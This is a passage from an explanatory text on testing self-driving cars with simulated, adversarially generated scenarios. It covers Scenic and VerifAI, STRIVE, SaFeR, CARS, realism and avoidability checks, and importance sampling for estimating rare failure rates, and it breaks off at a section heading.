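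Cross-entropy optimisation is one way to use these scores. The program draws a batch of scenes, selects those with the worst scores, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats. If a crossing car's speed can range from 5 to 12 metres per second and most bad runs occur between 9 and 11, later batches will concentrate there. The search will never sample 13, because steering changes only how often values within the author's ranges appear. Because steering favours failures, the share of failures in a steered sample does not estimate how often the system fails on the road.

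Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI to test a driving program in the CARLA simulator. In each simulation, the ego vehicle turned right at a junction while another car ran a red light. They ran 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, and the two cars came within 5 metres in about 21% of runs on one map and 17% on the other. The driving program did worst at junctions with four-lane approaches and a turning radius of about 6.5 metres, where the two cars often merged into the same lane at once. An engineer can act on that finding, but the percentages are a poor measure of everyday risk because every simulation included a car running a red light.

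### From simulation to a test track

A simulated failure may come from a fault in the simulator. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked for this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* by repeating selected simulated tests with a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car ran Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system. They scanned part of the site to build a detailed copy of it in a simulator.

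In the scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and continues. The Scenic program varied the pedestrian's starting time (7 to 15 seconds after the car set off), the distance walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. This is not necessarily a near miss, because the side of the car is only 0.95 metres from its centre, so the pedestrian could be about 1.5 metres from the side of the car.

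VerifAI generated 1,294 simulated cases, of which 2% were unsafe. The team plotted the results and chose seven cases to repeat on the track: two failures, three safe cases close to failures, and two safe cases surrounded by other safe ones. They left out a second group of failures, with late starting times, because their track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
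|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, far from failures | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Unsafe behaviour recurred in five of eight runs (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the pedestrian dummy. Safe behaviour recurred in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%). The simulator clearly helped to pick out dangerous cases, but eight runs are too few to measure precisely how often unsafe behaviour recurs. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 90%.

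Individual runs often differed greatly from their simulations. One case was safe in simulation, with a closest approach of 5.85 metres, but on the track the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy. In five runs of another case, the closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

Several things could have caused these differences. Errors in satellite positioning could shift the car's starting point, and a person triggered the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The simulated laser scanner returned fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different hardware. To separate some of these causes, the team took the timings recorded in four track runs and simulated each run five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths in position or timing. Simulated paths differed from real ones by 5 to 11 metres or seconds.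 Simulations of the same run also differed from one another by 1 to 4, even with identical inputs. The simulator was deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

Recordings from inside Apollo suggested why the six unsafe runs happened. In four, Apollo switched back and forth between giving way to the pedestrian and going ahead. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second beforehand.

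The track tests took about eight people half a day to set up and another half day for around 25 runs. If all eight stayed throughout, each run took about two and a half hours of labour, including setup, so testers can check only a small sample of a simulator's output on a track.

A track test checks whether the real car, with its sensors and software, fails in a physical version of the situation. This test also gave some evidence that the collision was avoidable, because the car passed safely in two of the four runs of that case. But it could not show that pedestrians pause this way, or how often, because the dummy followed timings that the authors had chosen. Any mistake in their view of how pedestrians behave would have carried over from the program to the track.

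### ScenicRules and coverage of a menu

By 2026, researchers were generating Scenic programs automatically and collecting them into benchmarks. For *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) built 200 common scenarios from a set of options. A vehicle can go straight, turn, change lanes or follow its lane, and a pedestrian can cross the street or walk along the pavement. These options allow 3,232 combinations for scenes with two other vehicles and a pedestrian. Chang and colleagues selected 100 that were as different from each other as possible, so that every combination left out differs from a selected one in at most two of seven attributes.

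They report 100% coverage of vehicle manoeuvres and relative positions. That is a fair measure of how well the 100 programs represent the menu, but it doesn't account for what the menu lacks, such as options for a cyclist, a reversing car or a towed vehicle.

A second set of 27 scenarios helps fill this gap. Chang and colleagues summarised reports of self-driving car collisions published by California's Department of Motor Vehicles, then had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash turn each summary into a Scenic program. Most of the programs needed only minor manual corrections. Because each scenario starts from a real collision, at least its outline has actually happened.

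The benchmark checks driving against 19 rules, from avoiding collisions to keeping the ride smooth. Depending on the driving program and the set of scenarios, between 76.6% and 99.3% of simulations broke at least one rule. A slight drift from the centre of the lane may be enough to break a rule, so a high rate does not necessarily mean dangerous driving. A second score weights each rule by importance, using 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. In a strict ranking, breaking one rule therefore adds more to the score than breaking all the rules below it. For a simple rule-based driver in scenes without pedestrians, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.127 in common scenarios to 0.470 in those based on collisions.

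VerifAI drew only 30 samples from each program and steered the sampling towards violations. With plain random sampling, 30 draws would have about a 1.7% chance of including a type of scene that the program generates once in 1,800 draws. Steering will improve on that only if earlier samples give some hint of where the rare failure lies.

### Language models that write the programs

Language models could in principle supply situations that a human author would not think of, but they still have difficulty writing programs for situations described to them. Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Chat2Scenic*, collected 123 descriptions from sources such as United Nations vehicle regulations and US crash data. Their system splits a description into parts, finds examples of similar code and has a language model write the program piece by piece. With the best model they tried, 76.4% of the programs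 ran.

A program that runs may still show the wrong scene. When a person compared the working programs with their descriptions, roads scored 90.7% for accuracy, moving objects scored 58.2%, and the overall score was 76.1%. Since only 76.4% of the programs ran, the system's combined accuracy was about 58%. The low score for moving objects is a serious weakness because the danger in a driving test usually comes from how other road users move. An older system that assembles stored pieces of code did much worse: 30.1% of its programs ran, and it scored 7.5% for moving objects.

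Crash reports rarely contain every number that a simulator needs, so automatic systems also have to fill gaps. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, used GPT-4o mini to read US crash reports and their sketches. On 50 cases, its summaries matched those written by people at least 97% of the time in each category. But the system assumes a speed of 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when a report gives none, and it assumes that the other vehicle is oncoming, the riskiest case, when no direction is given. Both assumptions are reasonable for a stress test, but they make the scene partly the programmer's invention, even though it carries the case number of a real crash.

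### What a plausibility rating of 4.765 shows

SCENGE uses a language model to invent the danger in a driving scenario. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, supplied the model with 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving licence test questions and 14 types of situation that lead to crashes, taken from a US government report. Given an ordinary scene, the model adds one road user who creates a threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, and the system writes this into a Scenic template.

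A second stage makes the scene harder by simulating ten background vehicles and adjusting the paths of the four that matter most. The adjustment brings them closer to the ego vehicle and into its line of sight to the threat, but penalises jerky movement. Three driving programs crashed in 82.0% of the resulting scenarios on average, compared with 75.1% for the best earlier method tested.

To check realism, Liu and colleagues showed 40 videos to 30 licensed drivers. Their 1,200 ratings averaged 4.765 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.934 for danger. These scores are strong evidence that the scenes did not look absurd. However, Liu and colleagues report no ratings for recorded crashes or deliberately implausible scenes, which would show whether the drivers could tell realistic scenes from unrealistic ones.

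The ratings are much weaker evidence that the scenarios occur. Thirty drivers who have each covered 200,000 miles have 6 million miles of experience in total. If an event happens once in 10 million miles, there is a 55% chance that none of them has ever met it. Drivers who have never met such an event can judge only whether it resembles things they have seen or heard about. SCENGE's scenes were likely to feel familiar, because the system built them from the rules and test questions that drivers study for their licences. Raters could also reject real events. Before the collisions in Phoenix, many drivers would probably have given a low score to a simulated truck travelling backwards and at an angle.

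The crash types in the government report are better evidence that the basic threats occur, but they do not support the second stage, in which four vehicles block the ego vehicle's view and its escape routes at the same moment. These vehicles follow fixed paths, so they will not brake or make room as real drivers might. Liu and colleagues say the combined movements in one example prevent any safe evasive action, so that scenario fails on avoidability. At least some of the crashes were avoidable, since one driving program trained on SCENGE's scenarios then crashed in only 3.1% of test scenes on routes it had not seen.

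Liu and colleagues also staged two of the scenarios on a closed road, 15 times each, at reduced speed. The test vehicle reacted too late to an emerging pedestrian in 73.3% of runs, and failed to avoid a speeding scooter during a left turn in 60%. Like the GoMentum tests, these runs show that a real vehicle can fail in such situations when they are staged. But they did not stage any scenarios that had been safe in simulation, so their results can't show how well the simulator separates dangerous scenes from harmless ones.

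## STRIVE and the search inside a learned model of traffic

A Scenic program reflects its author's view of how traffic moves. A tester can instead fit a model to recorded traffic and search inside it for crashes. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2022) did this with STRIVE, described in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*. STRIVE tests a planner, here meaning the software that predicts what other vehicles will do, chooses a path and controls the car. The planner receives the true positions of the other vehicles, so its failures come from errors in those tasks rather than in perception.

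### The traffic model

The training data come from nuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving clips that gives each vehicle's position twice a second. Rempe and colleagues cut these into eight-second scenes containing only cars and trucks. The traffic model receives the map and the first two seconds of a scene, and learns to predict the next six.

The model is a variational autoencoder with a separate latent point for each vehicle. A network called the prior uses the map and past motion to produce a normal distribution of likely latent points for each vehicle. Different points decode to different futures, such as slowing down or turning. The decoder works step by step and models all the vehicles together, so one can slow down for another. At each step it predicts how sharply each vehicle speeds up, brakes or turns, then applies standard equations of vehicle motion called a bicycle model,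 which prevent a car from sliding sideways however unusual its latent point is.

Training rewards predictions that match the recorded paths and penalises vehicles that hit each other or leave the road. The recordings contain no collisions, so both the data and the penalty make the model less likely to produce the crashes that a tester wants.

### The search for a crash

Each search keeps the first two seconds of a recorded scene and adjusts the latent points that determine the rest. Choosing each adjustment requires calculating how a small change would affect the planner's path, but many planners don't allow this calculation. STRIVE therefore adds a stand-in for the planner to the traffic model. After each run of the real planner, it adjusts the stand-in's latent point so that the stand-in's path matches the planner's. The average mismatch in position was at most 1.23 metres. A scene with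 ten vehicles took six or seven minutes, whereas estimating the effects by running the planner repeatedly would have taken hours.

The search then chooses the other vehicles' latent points to minimise

L = L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll.

The first term draws the other vehicles towards the planner's car:

L_adv = Σ δ(i,t) · ‖y(i,t) − ŷ(t)‖²,

where y(i,t) is the position of vehicle i at time t and ŷ(t) is the position of the stand-in. The weights δ(i,t) are proportional to exp(−distance) and add up to 1. If three vehicles are 2, 5 and 10 metres away at a single moment, their weights are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.0003. The search therefore concentrates on whichever vehicle is closest to causing a crash, and the tester doesn't have to choose one in advance.

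Two terms keep the traffic realistic:

L_prior = −(1/N) Σ γ(i) · log p(z(i)) and L_init = (1/N) Σ γ(i) · ‖z(i) − z₀(i)‖².

Here N is the number of vehicles, z(i) is a vehicle's latent point, p is its probability density under the prior, and z₀(i) is the point that reproduces the vehicle's recorded path. L_prior penalises improbable behaviour. Alone, it would pull every vehicle towards the centre of its bell curve, but L_init keeps each one near its recorded behaviour. L_coll penalises the other vehicles for hitting each other or leaving the road.

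The factor γ(i) is 1 minus the sum of vehicle i's weights in L_adv. In the example, it is about 0.05 for the nearest vehicle, 0.95 for the next and almost 1 for the farthest. The vehicle about to cause the crash, whose behaviour matters most, is therefore nearly exempt from both realism terms. Rempe and colleagues added this exemption because vehicles had difficulty hitting the planner's car when the penalty from the learned prior was large. The equations of motion still apply to the nearest vehicle, but they don't prevent it from turning across oncoming traffic for no reason.

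### The search for an escape

Some of the resulting crashes are unavoidable, such as when several cars box in the planner's car. STRIVE therefore runs a second search, which keeps the other vehicles on their paths and changes only the stand-in's latent point. This search looks for a path that avoids the collision and is still likely under the prior. If there is no such path among those it finds, STRIVE discards the scene.

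This search is given every other vehicle's future movements in advance, so finding an escape shows that one existed, but not that a driver would have found it. The search may also miss a possible path, so a failed search doesn't prove that escape was impossible.

### What STRIVE found

Rempe and colleagues began with 1,200 scenes and kept fewer than 500 that looked likely to produce a useful collision. They mainly tested a simple rule-based planner that could not change lanes. It crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the altered ones, and the second search found an escape from 86.8% of the crashes. They also tested a planner that replayed the recorded path without reacting. It crashed in 43.7% of scenes, and the search found an escape from 82.4% of those crashes. These figures do not measure how often a planner would crash on the road, because that would require weighting each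 scene by how often it occurs in real traffic.

To see what the learned model contributed, they built a baseline called Bicycle, which adjusts the acceleration of one chosen car without a traffic model. This table covers the scenes in which both methods made the replayed car crash:

| Measure | Bicycle | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking car's acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Attacking cars that left the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
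| Distance to the most similar recorded path | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Improbability under the traffic model (−log p) | 962.9 | 323.4 |
| Crashes with an escape | 73.4% | 83.5% |

STRIVE did better on every measure. The largest gap is in improbability, but that comparison favours STRIVE because improbability is scored with the same traffic model that STRIVE uses to generate its scenes. The other gaps are more convincing. All the measures are of paths, and the main comparison includes no human ratings.

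The crashes also helped improve the rule-based planner. Many head-on and rear-end crashes happened whatever its settings, because it could not leave its lane. Adding the generated scenes to the data used to choose its settings reduced its crash rate on new generated scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it on ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. With separate settings for dangerous moments, the crash rate was 54.3% on the generated scenes and stayed at 4.6% on ordinary ones.

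STRIVE can only change the motion of vehicles already in the recording. It cannot add a cyclist or a pedestrian, and it has little basis for generating a truck towed backwards if no recording contains one. Starting from recorded crashes would fill part of this gap.

### Tightening and loosening the prior

A simplified case shows why the weight on the prior matters so much. Suppose that one number z describes how another car behaves. Ordinary driving follows a standard bell curve centred on 0, and z = 4 puts the car exactly in the planner's path. The search minimises

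(4 − z)² + λ · z²/2,

where λ is the weight on the prior. The minimum is at z = 8/(2 + λ). With λ = 2, the search stops at 2, halfway to the crash, and running it for longer will not help. If a collision needs z to be at least 3.5, any λ above about 0.29 prevents it. With λ = 0 the search reaches 4, where the density is about 1/3,000 of its peak, and nothing would stop it from going further if the crash lay at 10.

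A strong prior therefore produces ordinary traffic and few failures, while a weak one can produce crashes that no real driver would cause. Rempe and colleagues balanced their terms by inspecting a small set of generated scenes, so realism in STRIVE still depends partly on human judgement, as it does in Scenic.

Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off more directly in *SaFeR*. Their traffic model works like a language model, but predicts a vehicle's next move instead of the next word. It has 3,969 possible moves, each combining one of 63 accelerations with one of 63 turning rates. At each step, SaFeR considers only the moves the model ranks most probable. From these it picks the one that brings the attacking car closest to the ego vehicle, unless a second network estimates that a crash would then be unavoidable.

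They first counted crashes with the ego vehicle replaying its recorded path. They then had a learned planner, DiffusionPlanner, drive the same scenes and counted how often it avoided the crash. The divergences in the table measure how far the attacking car's speeds and accelerations differ from recorded ones, and lower values mean a closer match.

| Moves considered | Crash rate | Planner avoided the crash | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
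|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 | 0.796 |

Raising the number of allowed moves from 10 to 20 nearly quadrupled the crash rate with little loss of realism, while a further increase to 50 added only three percentage points to the crash rate and tripled the speed divergence. Cui and colleagues therefore chose 20, which is a sensible setting for these data. But it excludes the other 3,949 moves, including any that a driver makes after pressing the wrong pedal. The cut-off also depends on rank rather than probability, so it excludes the 21st move even when that move is almost as likely as the 20th.

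Xu, Petiushko and colleagues (2025) control the same trade-off differently in *DiffScene*. A diffusion model generates the attacking car's path, and after each denoising step the program adjusts the path towards danger. The adjustment rewards getting close to the ego vehicle, colliding with it and blocking its route, and penalises unusual speeds. Raising the number of adjustments per denoising step from 0 to 30 increased both the crash rate and the distance from ordinary paths. At their chosen setting, the crash rate was 79% to 87% in three types of scenario, compared with 53% to 73% for a version of STRIVE adapted to the same simulator.

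### When a crash counts as avoidable

A high crash rate can be misleading. In the SaFeR experiments, an earlier method called Adv-BMT caused the most crashes. It hit the replayed car in 91.5% of scenes, but DiffusionPlanner could avoid the crash only 32.4% of the time. If the avoidance rate covers only scenes with a crash, as it does in STRIVE, Adv-BMT produced about 30 avoidable crashes per 100 scenes and SaFeR about 66. Without its check for unavoidable crashes, SaFeR's crash rate rose from 76.1% to 82.7%, but the planner's avoidance rate fell from 86.5% to 52.7%.

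Cui and colleagues describe most of Adv-BMT's crashes as theoretically unavoidable, but their evidence shows only that one planner, DiffusionPlanner, failed to avoid them. DiffusionPlanner also drove in some of the simulations used to train SaFeR's check, which may have biased the comparison in SaFeR's favour. A tester looking for faults in DiffusionPlanner could not use it as the reference, because every crash it failed to avoid would count as unavoidable.

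Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *ScenePilot* by separating what is physically possible from what the tested system can do. They train an attacking car by trial and error, using one score that estimates the ego vehicle's risk of crashing and another that measures whether it could still escape if it reacted instantly and braked or swerved as hard as physics allows. Training pushes the attacker towards greater risk while the margin for escape is sufficient, and pushes it back when the margin becomes too small.

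In ScenePilot's ablation, crashes were least frequent when the tested system's own ability was the only limit. In scenes where the other car runs a red light, the crash rate was 37% with this limit alone, 75% with the physical limit alone, and 93% with ScenePilot's combination of the two. For right turns, the rates were 12%, 74% and 91%.

Across eight types of scenario, ScenePilot caused crashes in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for the best earlier method. However, the three controllers in this test received only the distance to the next point on the route, their speed, their turning rate, and whether a vehicle was in front. A car with so little information will miss many physically possible ways to avoid a crash. In a separate test on left turns across traffic, three more capable systems crashed in only 11% to 16% of ScenePilot's scenes.

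### Three reference drivers

Regulators have a different standard. Under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, a crash counts against the automated system if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply this standard in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, which presents a generator called CARS.

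CARS repeatedly checks which nearby vehicle poses the greatest threat and lets that vehicle attack. A diffusion model generates the attacker's motion, after further training that rewards a steady approach and a collision. The reward does not account for whether the collision is avoidable. CARS checks this afterwards by keeping the attacker's path fixed and replacing the tested system with a reference driver. The main reference driver reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s², but never steers. Xiao and colleagues compared its results with those of a Japanese driver model and of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for keeping a safe distance.

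| Generator and setting | Avoided by UN model | Avoided by Japanese model | Avoided by RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE, city streets | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| SafeSim, city streets | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| CARS, city streets | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| CARS, Chinese motorways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| CARS, German roundabouts | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

CARS clearly produced more avoidable crashes than STRIVE by this standard. The SafeSim figures are rough, since they represent only about 29 crashes.

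STRIVE's 7.3% is far below the more than 80% of its crashes for which Rempe and colleagues found an escape. The two experiments tested different planners, which may explain some of the gap, but the standards also differ greatly. STRIVE's second search can steer and uses information about what will happen. The UN model only brakes, along the path that the tested car had already taken, and only if a slower vehicle ahead is moving sideways towards it. Head-on crashes were the most common type in STRIVE's original experiments, and braking alone will rarely prevent one.

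The choice of reference driver also matters within CARS. On city streets, all three reference drivers avoided the same 73.8% of its crashes, and all three failed to avoid 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on which driver the tester picks.

### The case for and against the filter

The main argument for an avoidability filter is fairness. Crashes in STRIVE were most often unavoidable when another car hit the planner's car from behind, and it would make little sense to blame the planner for a following driver's negligence. A planner can also learn more from situations where a better action exists. After Ruan and colleagues retrained a controller on ScenePilot's scenes, its crash rate on new routes fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. This is good evidence that the scenes are useful for training, although the controller was one of the simple ones with four inputs.

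The filter is harder to defend when the reference driver has the same limitation as the system under test. The rule-based planner crashed head-on because it could not change lanes. STRIVE kept many of these crashes, which exposed the limitation, because its second search could leave the lane. With a reference driver that could only brake, the filter would have discarded many of them as unavoidable, and the tester might never have noticed the fault.

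Reaction time raises a similar difficulty. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that brakes immediately at 6 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres to stop. With a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, it needs about 48 metres. If a stopped truck comes into view 40 metres ahead, a car that brakes immediately can stop in time, but a human driver with that reaction time would hit the truck. If we judge an automated system by what a human driver could avoid, we excuse it from this crash, even if faster reactions are one of the reasons for using it.

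A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't measure how bad the crash is. If the truck is only 30 metres ahead, a car that can't swerve will hit it under either standard. Braking at once reduces the impact speed to 6.3 metres per second, braking after 0.75 seconds reduces it to 14.8, and not braking leaves it at 20. Impact energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so braking at once leaves 10% of the original energy and braking after 0.75 seconds leaves 55%. The filter discards the scene in every case, although one system might leave its passengers bruised and another might kill them. The test therefore misses differences in c(s), the severity term in the formula for expected harm.

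Finally, a crash may be unavoidable only because the car was already going too fast when the danger appeared. A careful driver, for example, slows down before passing a row of parked vans. The first two seconds of STRIVE's eight-second scenes are fixed, so the second search cannot correct a mistake made during or before them.

These objections don't justify counting every crash against the planner. A tester can keep the rejected scenes in a separate set and compare systems by impact speed. This would avoid blaming the planner unfairly and still show differences in harm, though it would require some extra simulation.

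### Measuring whether traffic is realistic

Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 studies in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and found that researchers evaluate their methods with a wide range of measures, datasets and simulators. The five generators discussed here illustrate the problem, since no two use the same measure of realism:

| Generator | Measure of realism | Standard of comparison |
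|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | Acceleration, leaving the road, path distance, likelihood | Recorded traffic and a model of it |
| DiffScene | Three distances between paths, two between accelerations | A simulated driver |
| SaFeR | Divergence of speeds and of accelerations | Recorded traffic |
| ScenePilot | Share of moments with no physical escape | A physical formula |
| CARS | Share of time steps beyond limits on acceleration and jerk | Fixed limits |

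The choice of what to compare generated driving with can matter more than the formula used to compare it. DiffScene learned from 6,995 paths driven by programs in a simulator and measured realism by similarity to another such program. A low distance therefore shows that the attacking car moves like a simulated driver, but not necessarily like a person.

Different distances can also rank the same generator differently. In DiffScene's scenario where two cars cross paths, STRIVE's accelerations ranked second of seven methods by Kullback–Leibler divergence but fifth by Wasserstein distance. STRIVE came last of the five methods compared on the shape of their paths. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares probabilities as ratios, so it can become very large when accelerations common in one distribution are almost absent from the other. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, in m/s², the accelerations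 would have to shift for the two distributions to match. Both measures are valid, but reporting only one can make a generator look much better or worse.

SaFeR uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions P and Q with their average M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Measured in bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If recorded cars drive slowly half the time and fast half the time, and generated cars drive fast 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.15. But this measure discards the order of events and everything around the car. A driver who goes through a red light at 40 km/h has the same distribution of speeds as one who goes through a green light at 40 km/h.

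People can judge the realism of a whole situation. In *From Particles to Perils* (2026), 30 experienced drivers watched 12 videos of generated safety violations and rated how realistic the surrounding vehicles' paths were. They had to explain any rating below neutral. Such explanations can show whether a driver objected to impossible motion or to reckless driving, which does occur on real roads.

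### Whether a vehicle could follow the path

Checks of physical executability ask whether a real vehicle could perform the generated motion. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) propose such a check in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, as part of a five-part evaluation protocol. They set three main limits. The first concerns tyre grip:

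√(aₓ² + a_y²) / g ≤ 0.8,

where aₓ and a_y are the forward and sideways accelerations and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Sideways acceleration must also stay within 3 m/s², and sideways jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes, within 5 m/s³.

Mammen and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder trained on about 44,600 lane-change manoeuvres from German motorways. Its output looked realistic by the usual measures. For most types of manoeuvre, the generated paths also passed the physical checks about as often as the recorded ones. The exception was crossing several lanes to the left, where 98.3% of recorded paths met the jerk limit but only 76.6% of generated paths did. They think that the model had too few examples of this manoeuvre, and that small errors in speed become large errors in jerk.

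Their recordings also show why a fixed limit makes a poor filter. When cars crossed several lanes to the right, only 76.7% of the real paths passed all the checks. A filter with these limits would reject nearly a quarter of these real manoeuvres, probably including many of the most aggressive. Mammen and colleagues avoid this by comparing the pass rate of generated paths with that of recorded ones. If the generated rate is much higher, the generated driving is more cautious than real driving, which is also a fault in a test generator.

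Measurement errors can make ordinary driving look impossible too. Xiao and colleagues calculate that if positions are accurate to about a centimetre and recorded ten times a second, the error alone can produce an apparent jerk of around 20 m/s³. Their limit is 12.65 m/s³, so they smoothed the paths before checking them. After smoothing, 36.4% of STRIVE's time steps still exceeded at least one of their limits, compared with 0.04% for CARS. STRIVE's bicycle model prevents sideways sliding but evidently doesn't guarantee motion that a real car could perform.

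### Language models as judges

Some researchers ask a language model whether a driving scene is realistic. *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests how consistent the answers are. Its program, DriveRLR, slightly changes the numbers in a scene, describes each version in words and asks a model several times whether that version is realistic. The robustness score runs from −5 to 20, with higher scores for more consistent and confident judgements.

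| Model | Scenes judged correctly | Robustness | Robustness by road, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.3% | 10.74 | 7.16–16.87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.7% | 12.37 | 11.75–13.59 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 12.90 | 9.13–17.05 |

"Correctly" here means the model labeled the scene realistic. Wu and colleagues took their scenes from DeepScenario, a dataset generated under realism rules, and assumed all of them were realistic. A program that always answered "realistic" would score 100%, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would reject an absurd scene. GPT-5's low score also doesn't prove that it judges realism poorly, because some of the scenes may have been unrealistic.

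The small changes may not always be harmless either. For example, DriveRLR can multiply a vehicle's position by 1.01. If the position is measured from the map's origin, a car 300 metres away moves by 3 metres, almost the width of a lane, so a model's changed answer may be correct.

These are 2025 models, and newer ones may judge better. But Wu and colleagues also suggest using the robustness score to guide scenario generation, which would expose the model's judgement to the optimisation pressure that Theis warns about. A test made only of scenes presumed realistic also doesn't measure how many absurd scenes the model would accept.

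## Dense reinforcement learning and rare events weighted by their real frequency

A filter for plausibility or avoidability keeps or discards each scene, and a discarded scene no longer affects the result, however often it happens on the road. Testers can instead keep rare events and use a method called importance sampling. They make dangerous events far more common in the test than in real traffic, then multiply each result by its importance weight, which is the event's real probability divided by its probability in the test.

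### A one-in-a-million event

Suppose a lorry has a one-in-a-million chance of dropping its load in the test car's path each time the two meet. The tester raises this chance to one in a hundred, so the event's weight is 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001. In 10,000 simulated encounters, the load falls about 100 times. If the car fails in 50 of these, the weighted failures add up to 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005. Dividing by the 10,000 encounters gives an estimated failure rate of 5 in 10 million. With plain sampling, the tester would need about 2 million encounters to expect a single failure.

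A single failure would give only a very rough estimate. For a 90% margin of error no wider than 30% of the estimate, the tester needs about (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30 failures. The weighted test produces 30 failures in about 6,000 encounters, while plain sampling needs about 60 million. This 10,000-fold difference equals the factor by which the tester raised the frequency of the event.

The general formula is

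P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where n is the number of tests and xᵢ is the situation in test i. The real probability of that situation is p, the probability with which the test samples it is q, and I is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. Since the test draws each situation with probability q, the q in the denominator cancels out on average and leaves Σ I(x) · p(x), the real failure rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions. Multiplying each term by the severity of the failure would give the expected harm H instead.

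The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero for every situation that can both occur and cause a failure. If a realism constraint removes such a situation from the test, reweighting cannot correct the estimate.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in almost every run. Suppose the car also fails in a second situation, which occurs once in 100,000 encounters, but the tester didn't recognise the danger and samples it only once in 10 million. Out of 1,000 runs of 10,000 tests each, about 999 will never include this situation and will give a failure rate of around 5 in 10 million, when the real rate is 105 in 10 million. The remaining run will include it once, with a weight of 100, and give a rate of about one in 100. The average over all the runs is correct, but a tester who does only one run will almost certainly underestimate the risk by a factor of about 20.

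### Changing very few moves

The weight of a motorway drive is the product of the weights of all the moves by other drivers that the test altered. In one simulation, the vehicles near the test car made about 95 moves every 400 metres. If the test altered all of them and each had a weight of only 1.2, the product would be above 30 million, and estimates made from such erratic weights are nearly useless.

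Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, dealt with this by altering very few moves. They first built a model of ordinary motorway traffic from recordings of drivers in Michigan. Every second, each simulated vehicle either changes lane left or right, or picks one of 31 accelerations from −4 to 2 m/s². The probability of each move is based on how often recorded drivers made it in a similar position.

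The program then looks for moves that are worth making more common. For each nearby vehicle, it calculates the criticality of each possible move u:

V(u) = p(u) × (probability that u leads to a crash).

The second factor depends on how the test car will react, which the program doesn't know, so it uses standard models of driving as a stand-in. It selects the vehicle with the highest total criticality and draws that vehicle's move from

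q(u) = ε · p(u) + (1 − ε) · V(u)/ΣV,

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. All the other vehicles keep to their ordinary probabilities.

Suppose that ε is 0.5 and that a crash could happen only if a car in the next lane cuts in, which has a probability of 0.0001. The test makes the car cut in about half the time, with a weight of about 0.0002. When the car stays in its lane, the weight is 2. No single weight can exceed 2, because q is never less than half of p. This rules out weights like the 100 in the earlier example, and the same lower limit on q satisfies the condition for an unbiased estimate. But if the stand-in wrongly predicts that a dangerous move is harmless, that move may appear at only half its ordinary rate, and a short test will probably miss it.

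Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars in this environment, altering only 1.7% of nearby vehicles' moves for the first and 1.5% for the second. To reach a 30% margin of error, the first car needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million, and the second needed 23,200 instead of 141 million. When they repeated the tests ten times at each of three values of ε, the second car needed an average of 2,270 to 9,400, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

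### Learning when to attack

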